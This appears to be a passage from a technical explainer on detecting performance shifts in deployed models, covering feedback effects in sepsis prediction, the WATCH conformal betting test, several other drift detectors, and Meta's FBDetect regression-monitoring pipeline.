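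Researchers call this performativity, because the prediction helps to shape the outcome. The prediction can also affect the model's inputs. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so a doctor who already suspected sepsis could raise the score. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatments or tests. If doctors gave COVID-19 patients antibiotics as a precaution, those orders could also have caused some of the extra alerts in 2020.

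I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation with intensive-care data in which using predictive models could impair their own later performance and that of other models. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, lists a method for testing whether a model or an outside factor caused a change in the data. It also covers a framework for monitoring performance within specific subgroups, but the framework works only if the analyst can identify the model's causal effect.

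### Monitoring patients whom the alert did not affect

Monitoring only untreated patients excludes outcomes that the alert altered, but the group's average outcome can still change simply because doctors come to trust the model more. Doctors mostly treat patients with high scores, so the untreated are a low-risk group, and their average risk falls further as that trust grows.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, instead compare untreated patients who had the same predicted risk. If the model predicted 20% for a group, the question is whether the share who fell ill stays the same over time. They prove that this works under either of two assumptions:

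- **Conditional exchangeability.** Among patients with the same predicted risk, and the same values of any other recorded factors in the analysis, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. This fails if doctors act on something that nobody records, such as how ill a patient looks.
- **Time-constant selection bias.** Doctors may act on unrecorded signs, but the resulting difference between untreated patients and all patients with the same predicted risk stays the same over time. Suppose doctors treat the worst-looking patients at a predicted risk of 20%, so that only 15% of the untreated fall ill. If that figure later rises to 25%, the risk for the whole group has risen by the same ten points, from 20% to 30%.

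Each patient's outcome must also be unrelated to earlier patients' data once the analyst has accounted for the model's prediction. A hospital that keeps retraining the model must therefore use separate patients for retraining and monitoring.

The second assumption fails if doctors change how they choose patients at the same time as the risk changes. In a simulation of this worst case, the chance of detecting the change dropped by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider the coincidence unlikely, because clinicians would have to know exactly when the model got worse. A pandemic makes the coincidence much more likely, because it can change the patients and the doctors' decisions in the same weeks.

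Heavy reliance on a model also makes its faults harder to find. In another simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the true risk rose mainly among high-risk patients, the change took much longer to detect because hardly any of those patients remained untreated.

Feng and colleagues also applied the method to a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using real records from 2,434 patients. Monitoring started in mid-December 2019. The alarm came in late 2020, and the chart suggested the change had begun in May. They list three possible causes: the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, different people were having surgery, and the virus had affected patients' general health. The chart could not show which of these was responsible. They had also set the false-alarm rate at 20%, so the alarm alone is fairly weak evidence of a real change.

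A later paper, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), compares six charts for a model that predicts whether patients will have to return to hospital within 30 days. A doctor who sees a high risk can book a follow-up appointment, which may prevent the return. The charts differ in what they check and in whether doctors choose who gets an appointment or the hospital assigns appointments partly at random.

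| What the chart checks | Assumptions if doctors choose | Assumptions if the hospital randomises |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Conditional exchangeability, positivity | Positivity |
| Predictive values in chosen subgroups | Conditional exchangeability, positivity | Positivity |
| Overconfident predictions in subgroups | Conditional exchangeability | None |

Predictive values are the shares of positive and negative predictions that turn out correct. Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of getting an appointment and some chance of not getting one. The charts for predictive values require positivity because they weight each patient by one divided by the probability of the decision that patient received. If only 2% of high-risk patients go without an appointment, each patient in that 2% counts 50 times, and a few odd cases can dominate the result. This problem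 is more likely with a more accurate model.

In simulations, a chart that ignored the effect of appointments was the fastest to detect a rise in risk across the whole population, because its measurements had already worsened when doctors began to use the model. In other cases it was among the slowest. Of the charts that allowed for appointments, those that tracked overconfidence consistently detected changes best, but they can also raise an alarm because the model was badly calibrated for a small subgroup from the start. Randomisation sped up detection only when risk rose among patients with appointments, who were the smaller group.

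A hospital can never observe what would have happened to a treated sepsis patient without treatment, and randomly withholding treatment to find out would be unethical. If a chatbot's filter blocks replies that it predicts to be harmful, the operator can more easily check those predictions by grading a random sample of the blocked replies without showing them to users.

### Monitoring sepsis models since 2020

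Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital system can tune on its own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health organisations still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. After these systems switched versions, the old one kept scoring the same patients without sending alerts, so it served as a concurrent control. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84.

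Feedback could still have favoured the new version. The study's definition of sepsis requires a suspected infection, identified by a laboratory culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can therefore help create the case it predicted. This effect was probably small, because the recorded rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level at all four systems.

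The study also shows why hospitals need their own baselines. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set its alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. At those thresholds, between 74% and 87% of the patients who triggered an alert did not have sepsis.

Systematic monitoring of this kind is still uncommon. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. In its *Request for Public Comment* from September 2025, the FDA acknowledges that developers and regulators evaluate many devices mainly with past data or fixed benchmarks, and asks for practical ways to detect declining performance in use. Okunola writes in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that US and European regulators encourage monitoring without specifying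 methods, and that many health systems lack the equipment and expertise to do it routinely.

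## WATCH: a test that adapts to a changed mix of inputs

A risk-adjusted chart needs a model that predicts how likely each case is to go wrong. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a system's new errors with its past errors on similar inputs. The paper's example is again a sepsis model. The hospital doesn't need an alarm if its patients become younger and its records already include many young adults, whose risk is low and easy to predict. It does need one if patients become much older than those in the records, or if a new microbe makes children unusually ill.

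### Ranking a new error among past errors

The method starts with a calibration set, a collection of past cases with known outcomes. The analyst gives each case a score for how wrong the system was, such as the gap between a predicted and an actual medical bill. For a new case with score v, the conformal p-value is

p = (number of scores above v + u × number of scores equal to v) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of past cases, the count of scores equal to v includes the new case's own score, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. If two of nine past errors are larger than the new one and the other seven are smaller, p is (2 + u)/10, which lies between 0.2 and 0.3. A new error larger than all nine gives a p-value below 0.1.

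If nothing has changed, the new error is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This holds for any distribution of errors, provided the cases are exchangeable, meaning every order of the same cases is equally probable. If a fault makes errors larger, small p-values become more common.

### Betting that something has changed

A test martingale turns a series of p-values into a running measure of evidence. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a stake ε of −1, 0 or 1 before seeing each p-value. The p-value then multiplies the wealth by

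h(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5)

A stake of −1 gains from small p-values, a stake of 1 gains from large ones, and a stake of 0 means not betting. For example, five p-values might give the following results with a stake of −1 each time.

| p-value | Factor (1.5 − p) | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 2.03 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| 0.15 | 1.35 | 2.19 |
| 0.02 | 1.48 | 3.24 |

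A bettor who had staked on large p-values would have 0.13 left.

When p is uniform between 0 and 1, the average factor is exactly 1 for every stake, so no strategy can make money on average. The bettor's wealth is then a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value. By Ville's inequality, published in 1939, the probability that the wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c. This holds because a bettor who stops on reaching c still has an expected wealth of at most 1, so c times the probability of reaching c cannot exceed 1.

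A wealth of 3.24 is therefore weak evidence, since it could occur up to 31% of the time without any change. If the alarm is set at 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however often anyone checks, which makes the test anytime-valid. Each p-value can multiply the wealth by at most 1.5, so reaching 100 takes at least 12 p-values.

The bettor does not know whether errors will grow or shrink, so WATCH divides the wealth among the three stakes and shifts it between them by several fixed rules. One rule always divides its fifth of the starting wealth equally among them, so its gains and losses cancel and the total never falls below 0.2. Without this floor, a long quiet period could use up nearly all the wealth. Even from 0.2, the wealth must grow 500-fold to reach 100.

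WATCH also offers a second alarm rule, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds a new unit of money before every p-value:

R_t = (R_{t−1} + 1) × h(p_t)

Raising an alarm when R reaches c guarantees an average run length of at least c, the same kind of guarantee a CUSUM gives. Another option is to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) explains that this makes the average run length infinite but can make detection very slow when the change comes late.

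### Reweighting the past

The test described so far would still raise an alarm after a harmless change in the mix of inputs. Suppose a chatbot's errors on hard requests are always larger than its errors on easy ones, and a fifth of the calibration set is hard. Hard requests then get p-values between 0 and 0.2, and easy ones between 0.2 and 1. If half of the new requests are hard, half of the p-values fall below 0.2. A stake of −1 then gains 15% per request on average, and the wealth typically reaches 100 after about 50 requests, even though the chatbot treats each request as before.

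WATCH removes this effect by giving each past case a weight:

w(x) = how common input x is now / how common it was in the baseline

In the example, hard cases get a weight of 0.50/0.20 = 2.5 and easy cases get 0.50/0.80 = 0.625. The weighted p-value is the share of the total weight on cases with larger errors, with ties broken as before. Hard cases now carry half the weight, so hard requests get p-values between 0 and 0.5 and easy ones get p-values between 0.5 and 1. Each kind makes up half the traffic, so the p-values are uniform again. WATCH adjusts the past to match the current mix, whereas standardisation compares both periods on one fixed mix.

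The test can still detect a fault. If the chatbot started handling half of the easy requests as badly as hard ones, three-quarters of the p-values would fall below 0.5. With a constant stake of −1, the wealth would typically reach 100 after about 54 requests.

Real inputs have too many features for anyone to tabulate the share of each kind. WATCH therefore trains a classifier to distinguish recent inputs from baseline ones and converts its probabilities into weights. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input a 75% chance of being recent, that input's weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. WATCH updates these estimates as new inputs arrive.

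### The test on inputs alone

WATCH begins with equal weights. Alongside the main test, it runs a conformal test that ignores outcomes and scores each input by its distance from the nearest earlier inputs. WATCH starts reweighting when the input test's wealth passes a threshold. The results of the two tests together suggest what kind of change occurred.

| Input test | Main test | Suggested diagnosis |
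|---|---|---|
| No change | No alarm | Nothing has changed |
| Change | No alarm | A mix shift that reweighting can handle |
| Change | Alarm | Inputs too unlike the earlier ones |
| No change | Alarm | Concept shift, a changed relation between inputs and outcomes |

A very unusual input resembles few past inputs, so it carries much of the total weight itself. If its share is too large (10% or more when the system gives 90% prediction intervals), the interval would have to include every possible outcome to be safe. WATCH then sets u to 0, which lowers the p-value and triggers an alarm sooner.

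The diagnosis is only a suggestion, because a fault that coincides with a mix shift gives the same pattern as unfamiliar inputs. The main test also uses the gap between the system's answer and the correct one, so a change in either can trigger it. WATCH would indicate concept shift whether a new model version misquoted a visa fee or the government changed the fee. A fixed probe would distinguish the two cases.

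### Experiments

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH by using it to monitor a neural network on three tables of real data. The largest came from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US survey of healthcare use and costs, and had 33,005 records with 107 features each. They used a third of the records for training and a third for calibration, then presented 3,000 test cases one at a time. After the 500th case, they drew mostly younger, better-educated patients.

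These patients were easier to predict, and the network's 90% intervals contained the true value more than 90% of the time. The ordinary conformal test still raised needless alarms, because unusually small errors also count as a change. WATCH narrowed the intervals and kept their coverage close to 90%. Its average value over 200 runs stayed below the alarm threshold. The results were similar for bicycle rentals when the weather became colder and windier, and for a dataset on superconducting materials.

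The researchers altered the outcomes for certain kinds of input to imitate a harmful change. They compared WATCH with the ordinary conformal test and with risk tracking, a method designed to ignore harmless changes, from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022). In this comparison, risk tracking measured how often the true value fell outside the prediction interval. Each method had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

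| Data | WATCH: average delay in cases | Ordinary conformal test | Risk tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

WATCH thus detected real changes about as fast as the ordinary test. It was faster than risk tracking partly because it uses the size of every error and reacts to any change in it, while risk tracking recorded only whether each outcome was inside its interval and needed proof that performance had got worse. The gap was much smaller when both were compared at an average run length of 20,000. The delays for WATCH and risk tracking were then 102 and 111 cases on the medical data, 156 and 154 on bicycle rentals, and 143 and 193 on superconductors.

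Prinster and colleagues also tested WATCH on artificially distorted images. On handwritten digits, WATCH averaged 7.3 unnecessary alarms, compared with 25.4 for the ordinary test. On lightly distorted photographs, it averaged 12.2, compared with 34.3. It missed slightly more harmful shifts than the ordinary test in both cases (2.9 compared with 2.4 on digits, and 6.6 compared with 5.9 on photographs). On the most distorted photographs, WATCH missed fewer harmful shifts and took 130 cases to raise an alarm, while the ordinary test took 170. All these shifts were simulated and none of the data came from a language model, so the results don't show how WATCH would perform on a chatbot's traffic.

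### A corrected theorem

Early versions of the paper claimed that weighted p-values are independent for any data if the weights are exact. A later version gives a counterexample with three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are coin flips. The third repeats the second if the first two differ, and is another coin flip if they match. Each p-value is uniform on its own, but when the second p-value is below 0.5, the third averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. A bettor who knows this gains 8.3% on average by betting that the third will be low, so Ville's inequality no longer applies.

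The corrected theorem adds an assumption called bag sufficiency, which means that the next observation may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. After using Claude Opus 5 to review the theory, Prinster and colleagues found that this assumption was missing. The correction does not affect their experiments, in which the cases were independent.

Two other conditions matter more in practice. Once reweighting starts, WATCH saves computation by reusing one calibration set for every new case. If that set happens to contain too many small errors, all later p-values tend to be too small. The guarantee is therefore exact only if the calibration errors match their true distribution, which in theory requires an infinitely large set. The weights must also be accurate. In one simulation, WATCH raised an alarm when a simple classifier estimated the weights badly, but adapted to the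 same shift without an alarm when a neural network estimated them.

### Other definitions of a harmless change

Podkopaev and Ramdas regard any change as harmless if it leaves a chosen risk, such as the error rate, within a tolerance. Their method uses a confidence sequence, a series of ranges that all contain the true value at once with a set probability. It raises an alarm when

lower limit on current risk > upper limit on baseline risk + tolerance

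Suppose the baseline error rate is 10%, its upper limit is 12.5% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The alarm then sounds when the lower limit on the current error rate passes 17.5%. A true rate of 17% exceeds the baseline by more than the tolerance, but it would hardly ever trigger an alarm, because a correct lower limit stays below the true rate.

In the tests on distorted digits, only moving the digit within the image consistently did enough harm to trigger an alarm, although it is arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. In the tests on photographs with added fog, only the thickest fog did. A test for any change could correctly have raised an alarm for every distortion and every level of fog.

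When the data may drift, the method tracks the average risk since monitoring began, which can hide a late change. If the error rate is 10% for 10,000 cases and then doubles to 20%, the average takes another 30,000 cases to reach 17.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every observation. Shekhar and Ramdas instead compute one confidence sequence forwards from the start and another backwards from the latest observation, and raise an alarm when the two no longer overlap.

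Risk tracking requires correct outcomes for new cases, which may arrive late. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces these outcomes with a second model that predicts the size of the error from the input. The method uses labelled baseline data to choose a cut-off above which a large error is probable, then tracks the share of new inputs whose predicted error exceeds it. Its guarantee assumes that wrongly flagged inputs do not become more common.

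The error predictions were poor, but the flags were still useful. Across thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, flagging detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These results are not exactly comparable, because each method had its own definition of a harmful shift. On US census data from different states and years, flagging detected 48% of harmful shifts and averaging detected only 1%.

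The method has a serious limitation when used to monitor AI services. The flags depend only on the inputs, so the share of flagged requests would stay the same even if an operator replaced a chatbot with a worse one overnight.

*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) lets the operator name a context that may change freely, such as the time of day, the weather or the mix of known groups, and tests whether the data have changed in some other way. For example, if the context is the time of day, a batch of night-time wildlife photographs can contain only wolves and owls without counting as a change, even if the baseline also includes daytime animals. An owl in a daytime batch should count as a change.

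Their test measures the distance between old and recent data in the same context, then averages it over the contexts in the recent batch. To estimate how large a distance could arise by chance, it randomly reassigns the labels "old" and "recent", with probabilities that depend on the context. Suppose there are 1,000 old photographs, 200 of them taken at night, and 100 recent ones, all taken at night. Each night photograph then has a 100/300 chance of being labelled "recent", and each daytime photograph has no chance. The shuffled recent batches therefore also contain only night photographs, so the narrower context cannot cause an alarm. The test is for a single batch, so anyone who runs it daily has to correct for repeated testing.

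The methods would respond differently to harder requests and to a worse system.

| Method | What it treats as harmless | Harder requests, same system | Same requests, worse system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal test | Nothing | Alarm | Alarm |
| WATCH | A mix shift that reweighting can match | No alarm if the baseline has enough such requests | Alarm |
| Risk tracking | Any change within the tolerance | Alarm if errors rise enough | Alarm if errors rise enough |
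| Tracking predicted errors | Any change that doesn't bring more flagged inputs | Alarm | No alarm |
| Test given context | Whatever the recorded context explains | No alarm if the context reflects difficulty | Alarm if the test includes outputs or errors |

Risk tracking suits an operator who has to decide whether a service is still good enough, whatever caused any decline. WATCH and the context test are better suited to finding behaviour shifts because they compare the system's behaviour on similar inputs.

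### Monitoring-by-betting for text

All these tests require the analyst to choose beforehand what to measure, which is difficult with text because it can change in many ways. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) lets the bettor choose a new measure before each observation, using only earlier data. The bet's return is the measure's value for the new observation minus its average in a calibration set. A bet with stake λ multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + λ × return.

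One of their tests used restaurant reviews in which the share that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. Suppose the bettor scores a review 1 if it mentions ambience and 0 if it doesn't, and uses λ = 0.5. A score of 1 multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 1.24, and a score of 0 multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. The average factor is 1 before the change and 1.18 after it. The alarm uses the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, so its guarantee applies to the average run length.

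The guarantee is only approximate, because the calibration average is an estimate. With 30 reviews, the estimated 52% has a standard error of about nine points. Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length approaches its target as the calibration set grows, and 30 examples were enough in their experiments. The bettor must not see the calibration set, or it could choose questions on which that set happens to be unusual.

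The researchers built several automatic bettors. One converts each text or image into a numerical vector and trains a classifier to separate the observations before and after a suspected change. Another uses GPT-4.1 mini, a language model, to write key phrases for each observation and propose yes-or-no questions about what seems to have changed. An ensemble combines the two. For comparison, the researchers ran conformal tests with measures fixed in advance.

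On the reviews, the question-writing bettor soon wrote questions about ambience and detected the change fastest, apart from a test given the true difference between the old and new reviews, which was only slightly faster. A fixed measure based on sample sentences about ambience was surprisingly slow, so knowing what will change is not enough if the measure represents it badly. On bird photographs, where the share with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% or the share with white crowns from 30% to 95%, the ensemble was fastest and the question-writing bettor was second.

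The third dataset came from the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco. It contained clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe, and the clinicians' edits, from the 60 days before and after a known model update. All the adaptive methods detected the change much faster than the fixed ones. The ensemble and the bettor that used vectors did best, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the notes. The questions were more useful for identifying what had changed. They showed that clinicians restructured the drafts and removed unnecessary text less often after the update, which matched what many rheumatologists reported.

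This evidence comes from a real AI product, but it covers only one department and one update that the researchers already knew about. The method tests whether anything in the data has changed, so it does not adjust for confounders. Many patients with a different disease arriving in the same week could also have caused an alarm. A question such as "Does the note mention gout?" might then have helped trace the alarm to the patients, but Zhou and colleagues warn that the language model may identify something that merely accompanies the real cause.

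### Overlap between old and new inputs

WATCH can reweight only the kinds of input that the baseline contains. Suppose 10 of 1,000 baseline requests are hard, and hard requests then grow to half of the traffic. Each hard case gets a weight of 50, so ten cases carry half of the total weight. The effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) falls from 1,000 to about 40. If the baseline had no hard cases, no weights could make it match the new traffic. WATCH would then probably raise an alarm, which would correctly indicate that the baseline is no longer a valid comparison but would not show that the system had changed.

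Too little overlap between old and new inputs is a particular problem with text. After a major news event, a classifier can recognise many recent requests by a single name that nobody used before, and the estimated weights become extreme. Seegmiller and Preum's comparison of chatbot requests suggests that a launch in a new country would also leave little overlap. Prinster and colleagues add that even a manageable shift can look harmful at first, because the classifier has seen too few new inputs to estimate the weights.

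### Scarce labels and AI judges

The main test in WATCH needs the correct outcome for every case, which nobody knows for most chatbot replies. An operator could instead monitor refusals, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. But if the refusal rate rises from 2% to 4%, the average conformal p-value falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. Even with the best constant stake, WATCH's betting function would typically need about 7,700 requests to reach a wealth of 100. A bet designed for this change, which doubles the wealth at each refusal and lowers it by 2% otherwise, would need about 580.

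Another option is to have an AI judge grade all replies and people check a few. The glide statistical library's tutorial *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates 100 judged conversations a week, 20 of which people also review. The judge overstates the rate of hallucinations (invented facts) by ten percentage points, and the software uses the human reviews to estimate and subtract this bias.

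The operator wants an alarm if the true hallucination rate exceeds 30%. In one simulation, the rate stayed at 28%. Computing a new confidence interval each week gave false alarms in four of the 50 weeks, while an anytime-valid monitor gave none. In a second simulation, the rate began to rise after week 15, and the anytime-valid monitor raised its alarm in week 38. By then the true rate had been above 30% for about 20 weeks and had reached 55%. The alarm was late partly because the monitor averages all weeks since the start, and that average was still about 36%. The simulation also allowed a 30% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have delayed the alarm further.

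### Dependent conversations

Xie argues that exchangeability is hard to justify for language models, because users adapt to earlier replies and the results of tools feed into later prompts. Suppose each user sends two equally difficult requests in a row, and both get the same p-value. If the first p-value is below 0.5, a bettor who bets that the second will also be small gains 25% on average, even though nothing has changed. WATCH's strategy keeps money on bets that have recently won, so it could profit from these repeated p-values and raise false alarms.

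An operator can reduce the problem by scoring each conversation once, or only one conversation per user, but this leaves fewer observations. If the average conversation has ten requests, a test that needs 116 conversations to detect a change needs 1,160 requests. Xie proposes testing for a change in the distribution of scores given what came before, which allows for dependence but requires a model of normal conversations.

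### Confounders that nobody recorded

Reweighting corrects only for differences in the recorded inputs. If an updated AI judge grades more strictly, the input test detects no change, the main test raises an alarm, and WATCH suggests a concept shift. Context-conditional tests have the same weakness. Cobb and Van Looveren's method assumes that, after accounting for context, only the change of interest makes old and recent data differ.

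Recording more features of each request can help, but each one makes overlap harder to achieve. Reweighting can adjust for the hour of the day because the baseline contains every hour many times, but it can't adjust for the calendar date, which no past case shares. It therefore can't remove the effect of a one-off event that changes outcomes without changing the requests. To account for such an event, the operator needs a concurrent control, such as users still on the old version. If the test raises an alarm for them at about the same time, the new version is probably not the cause.

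## Meta's FBDetect: telling lasting regressions from passing incidents

A change-point test can correctly detect a change that isn't worth an engineer's time, because many changes reverse themselves within hours. Servers fail and restart, traffic moves between data centres, and updates take some machines offline for a while. FBDetect, a monitoring system at Meta, has to separate these transient incidents from lasting performance regressions, which are changes that make software slower or make it use more computing power. It doesn't evaluate the answers of AI systems, but anyone monitoring a chatbot has the same filtering problem, and Meta has published detailed figures on it.

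*FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that tracks about 800,000 time series from hundreds of services and detects rises as small as 0.005% of a service's processor use. On FrontFaaS, the platform that runs Meta's PHP code on more than half a million servers, a rise of that size wastes about 25 servers. Of the roughly 800 regressions a year on Meta's serverless platform, about a tenth are between 0.005% and 0.01%, and together these small regressions would have wasted around 4,000 servers.

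A rise that small disappears in the noise of a whole service. FBDetect therefore measures each function (a named block of code) separately, which avoids the kind of dilution that hid Claude's routing fault. If a function uses 0.1% of processor time, a rise of 0.005 percentage points is a 5% increase. FBDetect estimates each function's use by taking regular snapshots of what the servers are running. A function that appears in 8 of 100 snapshots uses about 8% of processor time. In a simulation with the work spread over 1,000 functions, measuring each function separately reduced the number of servers needed to detect a small regression from 50 million to 50,000.

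FBDetect runs a huge number of tests in parallel. Its change-point test uses a 1% significance level, so a single pass over 800,000 unchanged series would produce about 8,000 false alarms even if the test worked exactly as designed.

### From four million alarms to 210

FBDetect filters its alarms in stages, starting with the calculations that take the least compute. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025), a longer journal version, gives the number of alarms left after each stage. These counts cover sudden changes on FrontFaaS in one month.

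| Stage | What it removes or merges | Alarms left |
|---|---|---|
| Change-point test | | 3,960,000 |
| "Went away" check | Changes that have reversed | 10,850 |
| Seasonal check | Repeating patterns | 8,460 |
| Size threshold | Rises below the chosen minimum | 5,150 |
| Merging of repeats | The same change found in overlapping scans | 4,600 |
| Fast merging | Similar alarms from the same scan | 1,120 |
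| Cost-shift check | Work moved between functions | 650 |
| Slow merging | Related alarms from other scans and measurements | 210 |

The change-point test uses a CUSUM to find the most likely date of a change, then tests whether the averages before and after it differ. Yoon and colleagues write that ordinary change-point detection alone would have a false-positive rate of 99.7% in this environment, which is the share of alarms that the "went away" check removed on FrontFaaS. The check removed 98.8% on Meta's Python platform and 97.9% on its advertising services. Nobody could review four million alarms by hand, so these figures measure only the share of alarms the check discarded, and some of those alarms may have been real.

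The seasonal check removes repeating patterns with STL and compares the medians before and after the change. It runs late in the pipeline because STL's smoothing can blur a sudden jump. FBDetect uses a separate procedure for gradual regressions, which removes the seasonal pattern first and skips the "went away" check because it already analyzes long-term trends.

### Three versions of the "went away" check

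The first version of the check looked for a later change in the opposite direction that was large enough to cancel the first. It threw out real regressions because it treated a brief dip in the measurement after a lasting rise as the end of the rise.

The second version instead checked the trend with the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every pair of values and counts how often the later one is higher or lower. If the values were falling, the check compared the latest ones with an earlier period to see whether they had returned to normal. But Yoon and colleagues found that the earlier period quite often included an old spike, which made a new, lasting rise look normal by comparison.

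The current version avoids counting old spikes as normal. It divides the range of values into 20 bands and treats a band as normal only if it holds at least 3% of the baseline data. FrontFaaS has a ten-day baseline, so a band needs about seven hours of data to qualify. Suppose a chatbot's hourly refusal rate stays near 2% for ten days, apart from a five-hour outage at 6%. The outage is too short for 6% to count as normal, so a later rise to 6% can still raise an alarm.

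FBDetect keeps an alarm if this rule is true:

new pattern OR (significant AND lasting AND NOT gone away)

| Term | When it is true |
|---|---|
| New pattern | Most values after the change lie in bands that were not normal before, and their average is not below the lowest normal band |
| Significant | Values after the change reach at least the highest normal band, and their 90th percentile is above both the baseline's 95th percentile and the previous day's 90th |
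| Lasting | The Mann–Kendall test finds an upward trend that is steep compared with the usual scatter |
| Gone away | The last few values show that the rise has ended |

Because the conditions are joined by "or", an unprecedented level passes without any test of whether it lasts. An outage unlike anything in the previous ten days can therefore raise an alarm while it is still under way.

### Merging alarms and checking for shifted cost

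One faulty function can raise alarms for every function that calls it. The fast merging stage groups alarms by the shape of their series, function names and the recent code changes that might explain them. Engineers see one alarm from each group, chosen by a score that gives most weight to the absolute size of the rise. The slow stage then compares the remaining alarms with groups from earlier scans and with other types of measurement, such as throughput.

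A chatbot operator with separate charts for 20 topics in five languages would need to merge alarms in a similar way, because one edited instruction could set off alarms on all 100 charts. But merging can also hide a fault. Two of Claude's faults in August 2025 began within about a day of each other, and an engineer who received one merged alarm for both might have stopped looking after finding the first cause.

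The cost-shift check filters out false alarms that occur when programmers move code from one function to another, which raises the receiving function's processor time but leaves the total unchanged. FBDetect adds up the processor time of a group of related functions, such as those that call the suspect one, and drops the alarm if the group's total has barely changed. It ignores groups that are too large, because the normal variation of a group using 20% of processor time would hide a rise of 0.005%.

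Yoon and colleagues report that 34% of function-level alarms came from computing work moving between functions. That figure averages three services, including advertising, where the check was not run. The stage counts imply 44% for the other two. Topic labels can cause the same problem on a chatbot. If a new classifier files some questions about drug doses under "chemistry" instead of "medicine", refusals rise in one category and fall in the other. Only combining the two categories shows that the chatbot's behaviour has not changed.

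### Finding the responsible change

For each remaining alarm, FBDetect lists the code and configuration changes that went live just before it and ranks them. The ranking depends partly on how much of the rise occurs in snapshots that contain a function the change altered. In an example from the paper, a function's use rises from 9% to 14%. Snapshots that also contain a function altered by one code change account for 7 of the 9 points before and 11 of the 14 after, so that change could explain four of the five added points, or 80%. The ranking also depends on whether a change's description resembles the alarm, for instance by naming the same function.

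Feature switches make the search harder because developers at Meta often release new code switched off and turn it on later through a setting. The regression then starts when the setting changes, although no code changed that day. FBDetect tries to identify which functions read each setting, and developers fill in the cases it cannot handle.

In one month, FBDetect suggested causes for 75 of 217 FrontFaaS reports, and for 71 of those 75 the true cause was among its top three suggestions. Developers found the cause of only six others by hand. In a separate set of 61 real regressions for which FBDetect had suggested no cause, 28 had no single cause, mostly because a new feature made up of many changes was expected to use more resources.

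Since mid-2024 Meta has also used FBDetect to monitor the training of AI models. Another system, ServiceLab, repeatedly runs the same benchmarks, much like fixed probes, and FBDetect looks for shifts in the results. In one case there were 11,769 suspect changes, and ServiceLab found the cause by bisection, with 25 tests in four and a half hours. Meta (2026) reports that FBDetect now catches thousands of regressions a week across the company and still finds their causes mainly by traditional methods. An AI agent then drafts a fix for the author of the faulty change to review.

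### False alarms and misses

Developers gave a clear verdict on only 70 of the 217 reports. They confirmed 49 as real and judged 21 (30%) to be false alarms. Fifteen of the 21 were cost shifts, and only one was a temporary spike that the "went away" check had missed.

That one case probably understates the problem. Developers closed another 123 reports without a verdict, and some of those regressions had disappeared. Wang and colleagues later had a language model read developers' comments on 1,278 unlabelled reports. In 516 of them, or 40%, the regression had gone away and the comments did not explain why. Some of these were surely unrecorded repairs, but others may have been incidents that lasted longer than FBDetect's waiting period.

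Misses are harder to count, because people will probably also overlook a rise of 0.005% that FBDetect misses. FrontFaaS had four recorded performance incidents in 2023. FBDetect caught two, but developers did not act on them in time. Of the other two, one involved a measurement that nobody had connected to FBDetect, and the other was unrelated to code or configuration. A search of three years of incidents across Meta found one that FBDetect had caused, when its cost-shift check wrongly dismissed a regression and a large service began failing on 0.015% of requests.

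Yoon and colleagues also compared FBDetect with EGADS, a set of anomaly detectors from Yahoo. The only EGADS method with a tolerable number of false alarms missed 84% of the real regressions. The comparison favours FBDetect because all 76 real regressions in the test were ones FBDetect had found, so it could not miss any.

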